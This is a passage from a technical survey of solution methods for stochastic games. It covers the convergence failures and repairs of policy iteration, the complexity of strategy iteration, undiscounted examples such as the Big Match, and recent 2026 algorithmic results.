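Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proved convergence only under restrictive conditions, and the method does not converge in general. Van der Wal (1978), in *Discounted Markov games*, showed that it can cycle. The standard example has $\gamma = 3/4$ and one state in which play continues. Player 1 chooses up or down to maximise the payoff, and player 2 chooses left or right to minimise it:

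| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 3, play continues | 6, play continues with probability 1/3 |
| Down | 2, play continues | 1, play continues |

With a guess of $v$, the stage game is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 + \tfrac34 v & 6 + \tfrac14 v \\ 2 + \tfrac34 v & 1 + \tfrac34 v \end{pmatrix}.$$

Starting from 0, 12 and 4 in turn, this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 9 \\ 11 & 10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 7 \\ 5 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

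At $v = 0$ the equilibrium is up and left. If the players repeat that pair forever, player 1 earns $3/(1 - 3/4) = 12$, which becomes the next guess. At $v = 12$ the equilibrium is down and right, which earns player 1 $1/(1 - 3/4) = 4$ if repeated forever. At $v = 4$ the equilibrium is up and left again, so the guesses alternate between 12 and 4 forever. *Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games* (Ren, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gives a version with the signs reversed, in which the values alternate between −12 and −4.

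The game is easy to solve. Its value is 8, and the optimal choices are up and right, a pair that the method never selects. Value iteration from 0 gives 3, 5.25, 6.94, 7.73 and so on, converging to 8.

The shape of $T$ explains the difference. In this game $Tv$ equals $3 + \tfrac34 v$ up to $v = 6$, then $6 + \tfrac14 v$ up to $v = 10$, and $1 + \tfrac34 v$ after that. From any guess below 6, Newton's method extends the first line and overshoots to 12. From any guess above 10, it extends the last line and lands on 4. Only a guess between 6 and 10 leads straight to 8. Newton's method can overshoot here because the minimising opponent lets $T$ bend downwards as well as upwards. With a single maximising player, $T$ is a maximum of linear functions and bends only upwards, so every tangent lies below the curve and, after the first step, Newton's method climbs to the solution without overshooting.

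### Attempted repairs

In 1991, Filar and Tolwinski proposed keeping the Newton direction but shortening the step whenever the full step doesn't reduce the squared residual by enough. This fixes van der Wal's example. The full step from 0 to 12 is accepted because it lowers the squared residual from 9 to 4. The full step from 12 back to 4 is rejected because it leaves the squared residual at 4, and halving it gives the solution, 8.

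The published proof of convergence, however, assumed that the squared residual is smooth, as Pérolat and colleagues pointed out in 2016. Badger and colleagues used this gap to build a counterexample with three states and $\gamma = 0.6$, in which only the minimising player has a choice. State 2 gives a reward of −1/2 forever, and state 3 gives 1/2 forever. In state 1, the minimiser moves to either of them, at the same immediate reward of $-\sqrt{2}/2$. If every value estimate starts at zero, the two moves look equally good. If the algorithm then breaks the tie in favour of state 3, any step in the resulting direction, however short, makes state 3 look worse for the minimiser than state 2 and increases the squared residual. The search for a short enough step therefore never ends. If the algorithm had chosen state 2 instead, one full step would have solved the game. The original theorem required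 a different starting point, but a variant with $\gamma = 0.8$ fails from there too.

Winnicki and Srikant apply $T$ several times to the current guess before solving the stage games that supply the strategies, and they prove that this lookahead version converges exponentially fast. Two extra applications per round are enough for van der Wal's game. They change the guess from 12 to 10 and then to 8.5, where the stage game's equilibrium is up and right, and evaluating that pair gives 8. The error bounds for value iteration also give a depth that is enough for every game. With $H$ extra applications, each round multiplies the error by at most $2\gamma^{H+1}/(1-\gamma)$, which is below 1 for $H = 28$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ and for $H = 527$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. These are worst-case figures, but they suggest that lookahead may require a lot of computation when players are patient.

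Bertsekas's variant, in *Distributed Asynchronous Policy Iteration for Sequential Zero-Sum Games and Minimax Control* (2021), also converges, though Winnicki and Srikant note that it must store considerably larger vectors. Ren and colleagues start from the Hoffman–Karp evaluation instead and replace the opponent's exact best response with a smooth approximation. With this change, the method can handle large or continuous action sets but converges only to an approximate solution.

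The simplest repair is Badger and colleagues' residual conditioned policy iteration. Each round computes the Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak guess and checks its residual, the largest change that one application of $T$ would make. If the residual is at most $\gamma$ times the previous one, the algorithm accepts the guess. Otherwise, one version discards the guess and does one round of value iteration instead, while another improves the guess by value iteration until it passes. In van der Wal's game, the first version accepts 12, because the residual falls from 3 to 2. It then rejects 4, whose residual is also 2, and moves to 10 instead. From there it reaches 8 in one or two more rounds, depending on how it breaks a tie. Every round multiplies the residual by at most $\gamma$, so the worst-case number of rounds is no higher than for value iteration.

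### Measured running times

Badger and colleagues compared these methods on the large random games from their test of value iteration, and on small ones with 20 to 100 states and discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99. In each state, they drew each player's number of actions from 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10. They also tested robust Markov decision processes, in which an adversary picks the transition probabilities from a permitted set, including an inventory problem with 40 to 200 states in its large version. The median times in seconds were:

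| Method | Small games | Large games | Large inventory problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 3.4 | 253.0 | 23,629.6 |
| Winnicki and Srikant | 1.0 | not reported | not reported |
| Hoffman–Karp | 0.5 | not reported | not reported |
| Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak | 0.3 | 2.3 | 87.2 |
| Filar–Tolwinski | 0.3 | 2.4 | 86.9 |
| Residual conditioned, discarding | 0.3 | 2.3 | 87.8 |
| Residual conditioned, improving | 0.3 | 2.3 | 84.8 |

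The missing entries belong to methods that were too slow to finish large problems within the time limit. Value iteration had a longer limit so that it could serve as a reference. The convergence guarantee added almost no running time here, but the medians don't show why it is useful. In the inventory experiments, the Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak method got stuck in a cycle like van der Wal's, yet its median time looks normal.

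The size of the advantage depends on the problem. In a gambling problem where the only reward comes from reaching a target sum, value iteration took 107 seconds on the large instances and the residual conditioned methods took 54. On the small instances, Hoffman–Karp took 14.4 seconds and value iteration took 8.7.

### How many rounds turn-based games need

In turn-based games, the Hoffman–Karp method is usually called strategy iteration. Both players have optimal pure strategies, so it ends with an exact solution, but how long this takes is an open question. In the standard version, one player switches to the best-looking action at every state where switching helps, and the opponent then computes a full best response.

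Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick proved in 2013 that this is fast at a fixed discount factor. As Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, state the result for games without chance moves, $n$ states and $m$ actions in total require at most

$$\frac{6m}{1-\gamma} \ln\frac{n}{1-\gamma}$$

rounds. For 100 states, 200 actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, this is about 83,000 rounds, compared with up to $2^{100}$ strategy pairs. The bound doesn't mention the rewards at all. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the data have, and strategy iteration has this property when $\gamma$ is fixed.

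As with value iteration, the bound is no longer polynomial when $\gamma$ is part of the input, since adding another 9 to the end of a value like 0.99 multiplies the bound by more than ten. Some games do need exponentially many rounds. Loff and Skomra list such worst cases for Howard's standard switching rule and several others. *Simple Strategy-Iteration with Dantzig's Rule is not Strongly Polynomial* (Mei, 2026) adds one for Dantzig's rule, which makes only the switch with the largest immediate gain. The construction has $4h + 2$ states, no chance moves and a discount factor of $1 - 1/(100 \cdot 8^{h-2})$, and the method needs exactly $2^h - 1$ rounds. With $h = 20$, that is 1,048,575 rounds for a game with 82 states.

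In a one-player game without chance moves, Dantzig's rule is strongly polynomial at any discount factor, and the proof relies on the progress made whenever a switch creates a new cycle of states. In Mei's construction, player 1's switches create cycles that pass through both players' states, but player 2's best response immediately breaks them, so player 1 steps through strategies like a binary counter. A few months earlier, Mei, Sun and Ye (2026) had shown in *The Simple Strategy-Iteration Method is Strongly Polynomial* that the same rule is strongly polynomial at any discount factor if no cycle in the game contains actions of both players. They give chess and Go as examples, since repetition rules let one model these games as never returning to an earlier state. Mei's result shows that this condition can't simply be dropped.

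### Between the worst case and practice

Strategy iteration is nevertheless fast on the games people solve in practice. Two independent papers from 2026 offer an explanation using smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng developed to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast. An adversary picks the worst possible game with rewards between −1 and 1, and then every reward receives a small random error. For turn-based games without chance moves, Loff and Skomra prove that a version of policy iteration runs, with high probability, in time polynomial in the number of states and $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the standard deviation of the error. Asadi and colleagues prove a similar bound for the expected running time. This result is stronger because an algorithm that is fast on almost all perturbed games can still have an enormous average running time if the rest take exponentially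 long.

Both proofs show that random errors make near-ties between strategies unlikely. The optimal strategies then stop changing once $\gamma$ is moderately close to 1, so a solver can use that value, which makes the game easier to solve, even if the real discount factor is much higher. Asadi and colleagues' algorithm solves the game at $\gamma = 0$, 0.632, 0.865, 0.950 and so on, each time reducing $1-\gamma$ by a factor of $e$. After each solution it checks whether either player could gain by switching at the real discount factor, and stops if neither could.

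In Mei's main construction at $h = 20$, the smallest nonzero cost is about $2^{-58}$ and the largest is 1, so any realistic measurement error would swamp the differences that drive the counter. Bad cases do not require such tiny costs, however, because Mei also proves a superpolynomial lower bound for games whose costs are all −1, 0 or 1.

The smoothed bounds are too large to predict actual running times. The bound from Asadi and colleagues contains the factor $92m^2n^2$, which is already about 37 billion for 100 states and 200 actions. The explanation also does not extend to games with chance moves. Asadi and colleagues cite a 2023 superpolynomial lower bound for policy iteration on randomly perturbed Markov decision processes, which are single-player turn-based games.

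*Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm* (Zwick, 2026) analyses the fastest known randomised method for turn-based games with chance moves and any discount factor, which is a form of strategy iteration. The algorithm removes a random action that one player's current strategy doesn't use and solves the smaller game recursively. If the removed action would improve the resulting strategy, the player switches to it and the algorithm restarts on the whole game from the new strategy. Otherwise, the resulting strategy is optimal. When that player controls $n$ states with $m \ge 2n$ actions in total, the expected time is $e^{O(\sqrt{n \ln(m/n)})}$, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than $2^n$. With two actions per state, the expected number of improvement steps is at most $e^{2\sqrt{n}}$. For 100 states, this bound is about 485 million, compared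 with $2^{100}$ (roughly $10^{30}$) possible strategies. It is still unknown whether any algorithm solves all turn-based games in polynomial time.

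## Games without discounting

Discounting makes distant rewards count for almost nothing, which doesn't suit every problem. The operator of a server may care about its average performance over years, and an engineer checking a safety property may care only whether a system ever enters a bad state. Two undiscounted objectives cover most such cases. Under the long-run average objective, also called limit-average or mean-payoff, player 1's payoff from an infinite play is

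$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\; \frac{r_0 + r_1 + \cdots + r_{T-1}}{T},$$

where $r_t$ is player 1's reward at step $t$. The formula takes the lower limit because the averages may oscillate forever. Under the reachability objective, player 1 earns 1 if play ever reaches a target state and 0 otherwise. Reachability is a special case of the long-run average, since one can let play stay at the target forever with a reward of 1 per step and set all other rewards to 0. In both cases player 2 tries to minimise the payoff.

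Value iteration may still converge at $\gamma = 1$, even without its error bounds, but the strategies it suggests can be useless.

### Hide-or-run at a discount factor of 1

Without discounting, the runner's payoff is the probability of ever getting home safely. Each round of value iteration replaces $v$ with $1/(2-v)$. Starting from $v = 0$, the estimates are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, reaching $k/(k+1)$ after $k$ rounds. They converge to 1, which is the only fixed point because $v = 1/(2-v)$ rearranges to $(v-1)^2 = 0$.

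The game's value to the runner is 1. A runner who runs with a small probability $p$ in every round eventually gets home if the thrower never throws, and is hit with probability $p$ if the thrower does throw. This strategy therefore guarantees $1-p$, and $p$ can be arbitrarily small.

However, the runner has no optimal strategy, only near-optimal ones, because no strategy guarantees 1. If the runner never runs, the thrower can wait forever, and the runner never gets home. If the runner runs with positive probability in some round, the thrower can wait until the first such round and throw then, which hits the runner with positive probability.

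Shapley's method for constructing an optimal strategy fails here. In the stage game built from the true value, $v = 1$, the runner's only optimal strategy is to hide with probability 1. Doing so every round earns 0 against a thrower who always waits.

Solving a discounted game with $\gamma$ close to 1 gives a better strategy. The discounted value is $1/(1+\sqrt{1-\gamma})$, and the runner runs with probability one minus that value. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the value is 10/11 and the runner runs with probability 1/11, which guarantees 10/11 in the undiscounted game too. The error shrinks only like the square root of $1-\gamma$, so getting it below 0.01 requires a discount factor of about 0.9999.

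Reachability games are easier than games with long-run average payoffs. Everett proved in 1957 that both players have near-optimal stationary strategies in every reachability game. Player 2 also has an optimal stationary strategy, according to the review of earlier results in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026).

### The Big Match

Gillette introduced the Big Match in 1957. In each round player 2 secretly picks 0 or 1, and player 1 tries to guess the number. A correct guess of 0 earns 1 for that round, a wrong one earns nothing, and either way play continues. The first guess of 1 fixes player 1's payoff for all later rounds:

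| | Player 2 picks 0 | Player 2 picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 guesses 0 | 1, play continues | 0, play continues |
| Player 1 guesses 1 | 0 forever | 1 forever |

Player 2 can hold the average to 1/2 by tossing a coin in every round. Whether player 1 can secure 1/2 is much less obvious.

Player 1 cannot guarantee a positive average with a stationary strategy, or with one that also depends on the round number. Under any such strategy, the probability that player 1 first guesses 1 after round $T$ tends to zero as $T$ grows. Player 2 can choose $T$ so that this probability is below $\varepsilon$, pick 0 through round $T$, and pick 1 afterward. If player 1 guesses 1 by round $T$, the guess is wrong and earns 0 forever. If player 1 never guesses 1, every guess after round $T$ is wrong. Player 1's average is therefore zero except with probability below $\varepsilon$.

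Blackwell and Ferguson showed in 1968 that player 1 can get as close to 1/2 as desired by remembering player 2's choices. In one of their strategies, player 1 keeps a counter $m$, which goes up by one when player 2 picks 0 and down by one when player 2 picks 1. In each round player 1 guesses 1 with probability $1/m^2$. When player 2 has been picking 0, guessing 0 has worked well and player 1 rarely risks guessing 1. When player 2 keeps picking 1, the counter falls and player 1 becomes likely to guess 1, which would have been right in those rounds.

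To see what this guarantees, assign the value $(m-1)/(2m)$ to having the counter at $m$ with play still going. For $m$ above 1, the expected value after one more round is

$$\frac{1}{m^2} + \left(1-\frac{1}{m^2}\right)\frac{m-2}{2(m-1)} = \frac{m-1}{2m}$$

if player 2 picks 1, and

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{m^2}\right)\frac{m}{2(m+1)} = \frac{m-1}{2m}$$

if player 2 picks 0. Player 2's choice makes no difference. At $m = 1$ player 1 guesses 1 for certain, which earns at least the assigned value of 0. Since that value is always below 1/2, the chance of having won plus half the chance that play continues never falls below the starting value. If play continues forever, the counter never drops below 1, so player 2 picks 0 at least half the time in the long run and player 1 averages at least 1/2. A player who starts the counter at 50 therefore secures at least 49/100.

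The counter has no upper limit, so the strategy needs unlimited memory. Asadi and Chatterjee cite Blackwell and Ferguson for the fact that near-optimal play for long-run averages can require such memory.

### The value still exists

Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that every finite two-player zero-sum stochastic game has a value under the long-run average objective. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, player 1 has a strategy that guarantees at least the value minus $\varepsilon$, and player 2 has one that limits player 1 to at most the value plus $\varepsilon$. The value equals the limit of $(1-\gamma)v_\gamma$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1, where $v_\gamma$ is the discounted value. The factor $1-\gamma$ turns a discounted total into a weighted average.

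The strategies don't carry over in the same way. In the Big Match, $(1-\gamma)v_\gamma$ is 1/2 at every discount factor. Player 1's optimal strategy in the discounted game guesses 1 with probability $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$, or 1/101 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If player 1 uses this strategy in the undiscounted game, player 2 can always pick 0. Player 1 eventually guesses 1 and is wrong, so their long-run average payoff is zero. Mertens and Neyman's strategies keep adjusting the discount factor in response to past payoffs, somewhat as the counter does.

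### When to stop without a contraction

Under discounting, a small change in the latest round proves that the estimate is accurate, but at $\gamma = 1$ it does not. In hide-or-run, the change first falls below 0.0001 in round 100, when the estimate is 100/101. The error is still about 0.0099, roughly a hundred times the tolerance. In *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games*, Phalakarn and Hasuo (2026) note that stopping when the change is small is common but carries no guarantee, and that they know of no way to get one using only the sequence of estimates that starts at zero.

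Bounded value iteration adds a second sequence that starts at the highest possible payoff. Raising the values used in an update never lowers the result, so the first sequence stays at or below the true values and the second stays at or above them. Once the two sequences are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other at every state, their midpoint is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value at each state. In hide-or-run, the upper sequence stays at 1 and the lower sequence reaches 0.98 after 49 rounds, so the midpoint, 0.99, is within 0.01 of the true value.

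This works only if the update has a single fixed point. Suppose there is no thrower but the path is icy, so a runner who leaves the bush gets home half the time and otherwise falls and loses. Staying behind the bush changes nothing, so the update replaces $v$ with $\max(v, 1/2)$. The lower sequence reaches the correct value, 1/2, in one round, but the upper one stays at 1 forever. Every number from 1/2 to 1 is a fixed point, because the update values staying put at $v$, even though a runner who stays forever never gets home.

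The usual fix for turn-based reachability games is to find end components, which are groups of states where play can remain forever, and lower the upper bound in each group to the value of its best exit, which is 1/2 here. In a game, the algorithm must also determine which player can force play to leave.

Phalakarn and Hasuo extend bounded value iteration to turn-based parity games, in which every state has a number and player 1 wins if the smallest number that recurs infinitely often is even. In these games, the true winning probabilities may be neither the lowest nor the highest fixed point, so their algorithm also computes, as the bounds change, the states from which each player can win with probability 1. They prove that the bounds converge, but a sound stopping rule doesn't guarantee that the iteration is fast.

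### Doubly exponential worst cases

With simultaneous moves, convergence can be extraordinarily slow. A chain of hide-or-run games, equivalent to a game that Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen studied in 2009, shows why. The runner has to pass $n$ bushes, and the thrower has a fresh snowball at each. The runner reaches the next bush, or home if at the last one, by hiding when the thrower throws or running when the thrower waits. A runner who runs when the thrower throws loses the game, and one who hides when the thrower waits goes back to the first bush.

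The value is 1 however many bushes there are. But suppose that the runner wants a stationary strategy that guarantees 10/11, and let $p_i$ be the probability of running at bush $i$. The thrower can decide to throw only at bush $i$ and wait everywhere else. Each time the runner arrives at bush $i$, the snowball hits with probability $p_i$. To get home from there, the runner has to survive the throw and then run at every later bush, which has probability at most $p_{i+1} p_{i+2} \cdots p_n$. Otherwise the runner goes back to the start and tries again. For the runner to get home with probability 10/11, a hit must be at most a tenth as likely as getting home, so

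$$p_i \le \tfrac{1}{10}\; p_{i+1}\, p_{i+2} \cdots p_n.$$

The runner may run at the last bush with probability at most $10^{-1}$, and the exponent doubles with each earlier bush, giving $10^{-2}$, $10^{-4}$, $10^{-8}$ and so on. With seven bushes, the limit at the first is $10^{-64}$.

Value iteration is just as slow on this game. Its estimate after $k$ rounds is the best guaranteed chance of getting home within $k$ rounds. If that chance were 0.92, the game would be worth more than 10/11 at a discount factor of $1 - 1/(100k)$, so some stationary strategy would guarantee that much. Such a strategy needs at least $10^{64}$ rounds on average to pass the first bush when the thrower waits, and discounting would push its payoff below 10/11 unless $k$ were above $10^{62}$. Value iteration therefore needs more than $10^{62}$ rounds to raise its estimate at the first bush to 0.92, even though the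 game has only seven states and two actions per player. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen proved in 2011 that strategy iteration can also take doubly exponentially many rounds on reachability games.

Replacing the long-run average with a discounted game does not avoid the problem either. According to Asadi and Chatterjee, a discount factor of $1-2^{-2^B}$ is always close enough to 1 to achieve a given accuracy, where $B$ is polynomial in the size of the input. Even with $B = 10$, the distance from 1 is $2^{-1024}$, or about $10^{-308}$.

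### Complexity with simultaneous moves

These numbers rule out the obvious algorithms but do not show that the problem itself is hard. Asadi and Chatterjee prove that approximating the value, for reachability or long-run averages, is in TFNP, the class of search problems in which a solution always exists and an algorithm can check any proposed solution in polynomial time. Earlier proofs needed a checker that could also call an oracle for NP, the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have proofs checkable in polynomial time.

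Near-optimal strategies would be a natural certificate, but their probabilities can be too small to write out in full. Floating-point notation keeps $2^{-2^n}$ short, but $\tfrac12 - 2^{-2^n}$ still needs $2^n - 1$ significant binary digits. Asadi and Chatterjee write each number as a sum of signed powers of two, with the exponents in binary, so this difference has two terms. They show that a checker can add, multiply and compare such sums exactly in polynomial time.

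The certificate contains a strategy for each player in a discounted game with $\gamma$ extremely close to 1, together with lower and upper bounds on what each strategy guarantees. The checker fixes one player's strategy and applies the other player's update once. If no lower bound goes down and no upper bound goes up, the true values lie between the bounds. Checking takes one round, even where value iteration would need $10^{62}$ rounds to find the answer. The hard part of the proof is showing that such short bounds always exist.

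Membership in TFNP does not supply a fast way to find the certificate. It does make it unlikely that the approximation problem is NP-hard, because the corresponding yes-or-no question, whether the value lies clearly above or clearly below a threshold, is in both NP and coNP. (In coNP, it is the "no" answers that have proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.)

Deciding exactly whether the value is at least a given rational number looks harder. Asadi and Chatterjee prove that it is at least as hard as PosSLP, which asks whether a short program computes a positive integer. The program starts from 0 and 1, and each step adds, subtracts or multiplies two earlier results. Ten squarings turn 2 into a number with 309 digits, so running the program to check the sign can take exponential time. The reduction builds a state in which both players randomise and whose value encodes a product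 of two other values. It works even with two actions per player, no chance moves and a threshold of 1/2. As an upper bound, they show that the question and its negation both reduce to whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Algorithms for that problem need only polynomial memory but may take exponential time.

### Complexity with turn-based moves

In turn-based games, both players have optimal pure stationary strategies for long-run average and reachability objectives, so they need neither vanishing probabilities nor unlimited memory. How fast an algorithm could find those strategies remained open for decades. Before 2026, the best randomised algorithms were subexponential and every known deterministic one took exponential time in the worst case, according to *Faster Algorithm for Turn-based Stochastic Games with Bounded Treewidth* by Chatterjee, Meggendorfer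 and colleagues.

That changed in October 2026, when OpenAI released a collection of 722 mathematical manuscripts, which Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, described the next day. One of them, dated October 5, gives a deterministic algorithm that finds the states from which player 1 can secure a long-run average of at least zero. For an input of $L$ bits, as Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, report, it takes

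$$2^{O((\log (L+2))^2)}$$

bit operations. Subtracting a constant from every reward turns this into a test for any other threshold, and repeated tests then locate the value. The bound is quasipolynomial, which means that the exponent grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size. It is still far from practical. For an input of 1,000 bits, with the hidden constant set to 1, it comes to about $2^{100}$.

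*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026), from the same month, reaches a quasipolynomial bound by a different method. OpenAI's algorithms use the fact that raising a guess never lowers its update, whereas this one works for any contraction in the largest-difference norm. It keeps a cube that contains the fixed point and, in each round, moves one face inward along every dimension, which shortens each side by an eighth. After 35 rounds the cube has less than a hundredth of its original width, whatever the discount factor. Most of the computation goes into deciding which faces are safe to move. The algorithm solves problems with half as many dimensions to get weak evidence about each face, then combines many such answers by a weighted vote.

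Simultaneous-move discounted games are also contractions, so this method approximates their values in quasipolynomial time. This holds even when $\gamma$ is part of the input, where value iteration can take exponentially many rounds. The method does not give a quasipolynomial bound for undiscounted simultaneous-move games, because its running time depends on the logarithm of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is exponential in the input size for the discount factors those games need.

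In November 2026, Lu and colleagues proved a polynomial bound for games with a fixed number $k$ of random positions, where chance picks the next move. Their algorithm returns exact values and optimal strategies in $N^{O(2^k)}$ operations, where $N$ measures the size of the game graph. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the rewards or the number of digits in the probabilities. When $k = 0$, meaning the game has no chance moves, the algorithm is strongly polynomial both for long-run averages and at any discount factor $\gamma$, whereas the known bounds for strategy iteration grow as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

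For games without chance moves, the algorithm keeps a strategy for each player and computes what each guarantees. Each round updates both strategies together and at least halves the largest gap between the two guarantees. With halving alone, the number of rounds could depend on the number of digits in the data, but Lu and colleagues show that the possible gaps fall into polynomially many ranges of size. To handle a random position, they replace it with an ending of unknown payoff and search for the payoff that is consistent with the rest of the game. Every comparison in that search may require solving the smaller game again, so each extra random position roughly squares the running time. With ten random positions, the exponent in the running time is on the order of 1,000.

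A polynomial-time algorithm has now also appeared for finding optimal strategies in turn-based games in general, also called zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. This answers the question that work on strategy iteration had left open. Kalai (2026) lists the algorithm on November 28 in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, among recent advances connected with linear programming. Andersson and Miltersen showed in 2009 that the discounted, long-run average and reachability versions reduce to one another in polynomial time, so an efficient algorithm for one gives efficient algorithms for all three.

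The result also removes the main evidence that undiscounted simultaneous-move games are hard to approximate. That evidence was that approximating them is at least as hard as solving turn-based reachability games, which now have a polynomial-time algorithm. It is still open whether simultaneous-move games can be approximated in polynomial time.

### What average-reward learning has to assume

A learner without the model faces a further difficulty, because one early mistake can fix its long-run average payoff. In the Big Match, a learner can discover the payoff from guessing 1 only by guessing it, and play then never returns to that choice.

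Convergence proofs for average-reward learning therefore usually assume that no action does permanent damage. Ergodicity, a common assumption, requires play to visit every state infinitely often with probability 1, whatever strategies the players use. A weaker version requires only that play always eventually reaches one particular state. Either assumption makes the value the same from every starting state, so the learner can estimate a single long-run average and how much better or worse each state is than the others.

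Neither version holds in hide-or-run or the Big Match. A learner can instead restart the game each time it ends and cut off plays that run too long, but this changes the problem. With a cut-off of 100 rounds, hide-or-run is worth 100/101 to the runner, and the optimal strategy depends on how many rounds are left.

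## Why backing up values fails when interests are mixed

One way to extend value iteration to general-sum games is to replace the minimax value of each stage game with equilibrium payoffs, one per player at every state. Several well-known learning algorithms are sampled versions of this method. It works in some special classes of game, but in others it never converges, even with only two states and two actions.

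### The argument for the method

1. Every finite discounted game has a Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies, by Fink's theorem.
2. Every stage game has a Nash equilibrium too, because it is a finite one-shot game.
3. Stationary strategies form an equilibrium of the whole game exactly when, at every state, their action probabilities form an equilibrium of the stage game built from the payoffs that those strategies earn.
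4. So one can start from any guess, find an equilibrium of each stage game, take the players' payoffs in it as the next guess, and repeat until the guess stops changing.

The first three steps are correct, and if the guess in step 4 stops changing, the resulting strategies are an equilibrium. But the argument doesn't prove that the guess will stop changing. It must in a zero-sum game, because the value of a stage game is unique and can't change by more than the largest change in any entry, but neither fact holds in general-sum games.

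Consider this stage game, in which $t$ stands for a continuation payoff that changes from round to round:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1 | 2, $t$ |
| Right | $t$, 2 | $3+t$, $3+t$ |

If $t$ is below −1, the only equilibrium is for both to play left, which pays each player 1. If $t$ is above 1, the only equilibrium is for both to play right, which pays more than 4. In between, both of these are equilibria, and there is a third in which the players randomise and earn $(3-t)/2$ each. The three payoffs differ at every $t$ strictly between −1 and 1, and the randomised payoff doesn't connect the other two because it falls from 2 to 1 as $t$ rises. Whatever rule picks the equilibrium, the payoff must therefore jump at some $t$, where a tiny change in the guess has a large effect on the next guess.

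Multiple equilibria are not the only problem. Bowling (2000), in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, gives a pair of stage games that each have a single equilibrium. With his parameter set to 0.1, they are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1,\ 1 & 0.8,\ 1.1 \\ 1.1,\ 0.8 & 0.9,\ 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1.1,\ 1.1 & 0.9,\ 1 \\ 1,\ 0.9 & 0.8,\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

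No entry differs by more than 0.1 between the two games. In the game on the left, both players do best with their second action whatever the other does, and each earns 0.9. In the game on the right, both do best with their first action, and each earns 1.1. An error of 0.1 in the entries therefore produces an error of 0.2 in the values, or 0.18 after discounting by $\gamma = 0.9$, so the operator is not a contraction. In a zero-sum game, a player who kept the old optimal mix would lose at most 0.1 of the old value. Here that bound fails because each player's equilibrium payoff also depends on which action the opponent prefers, and the opponent's preference has changed.

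Bowling's example rules out the contraction proof, but it doesn't show that value iteration fails to converge. Players make a choice at only one state of his game and never return to it, so value iteration still converges to the right values.

### A game with no pure stationary equilibrium

*Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) raises a stronger objection. It uses turn-based games with two players, two states, at most two actions per state and no chance moves. The main example is like two players passing a ball. Whoever holds the ball chooses to keep it or pass it, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 3/4$.

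| Choice | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns | Next holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 | Player 1 |
| Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 | Player 2 |
| Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 | Player 2 |
| Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 | Player 1 |

Keeping the ball forever is worth $1/(1-3/4) = 4$ to either player. If player 2 always keeps it, player 1 should send it, because player 1 then earns 3 at every later step, which is worth 9 in total. If player 1 always sends, player 2 should send too, because the ball comes straight back with a reward of 3, for a total of 36/7, or about 5.14. If player 2 always sends, player 1 should keep the ball, because passing it back and forth earns player 1 nothing. If player 1 always keeps it, player 2 should too, because a ball sent away never returns. Therefore, in every pair of pure stationary strategies, one player gains by switching.

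Zinkevich and colleagues prove that the game has only one stationary equilibrium, in which both players randomise. Player 1 must be indifferent between keeping, which is worth 4, and sending, which is worth $3/4$ of player 1's expected value when player 2 has the ball. That expected value must therefore be $16/3$. If player 2 sends with probability $q$, the expected value is $3q + 7(1-q)$, so $q = 5/12$. Player 2 must also be indifferent, which requires player 1 to send with probability $2/3$.

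Players never need to randomise in zero-sum turn-based games. When interests in a turn-based game are mixed, randomising serves only to keep the other player indifferent, since each player sees every move before replying.

### Why action values don't identify the strategies

An action value $Q_i(s,a)$ is what player $i$ can expect if the players choose $a$ at state $s$ and follow the equilibrium afterward. In the ball game, the equilibrium action values are:

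| Choice | Value to player 1 | Value to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 4 | 4 |
| Player 1 sends | 4 | 6 |
| Player 2 keeps | 7 | 4 |
| Player 2 sends | 3 | 4 |

Value iteration chooses its strategies from tables like this one. Here, each player's two options are both worth 4 to that player, so every mix is an equilibrium of the stage game, and the table gives no basis for choosing 2/3 or 5/12.

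A better rule for choosing policies from the table would not help, because a different game can have the same table but require a different policy. Suppose that player 1 earns 0.5 instead of 0 for sending, and 3.5 instead of 3 when player 2 keeps the ball. For player 1 to be indifferent, player 2's possession must now be worth 14/3 to player 1, since $0.5 + \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac{14}{3} = 4$. All eight action values stay the same. But if player 2 sends with probability $q$, that possession is worth $3q + 7(1-q)$ to player 1, so $q$ must rise from 5/12 to 7/12. If player 2 still sent with probability 5/12, player 1 could earn about 5.52 by always sending, compared with 4 for keeping.

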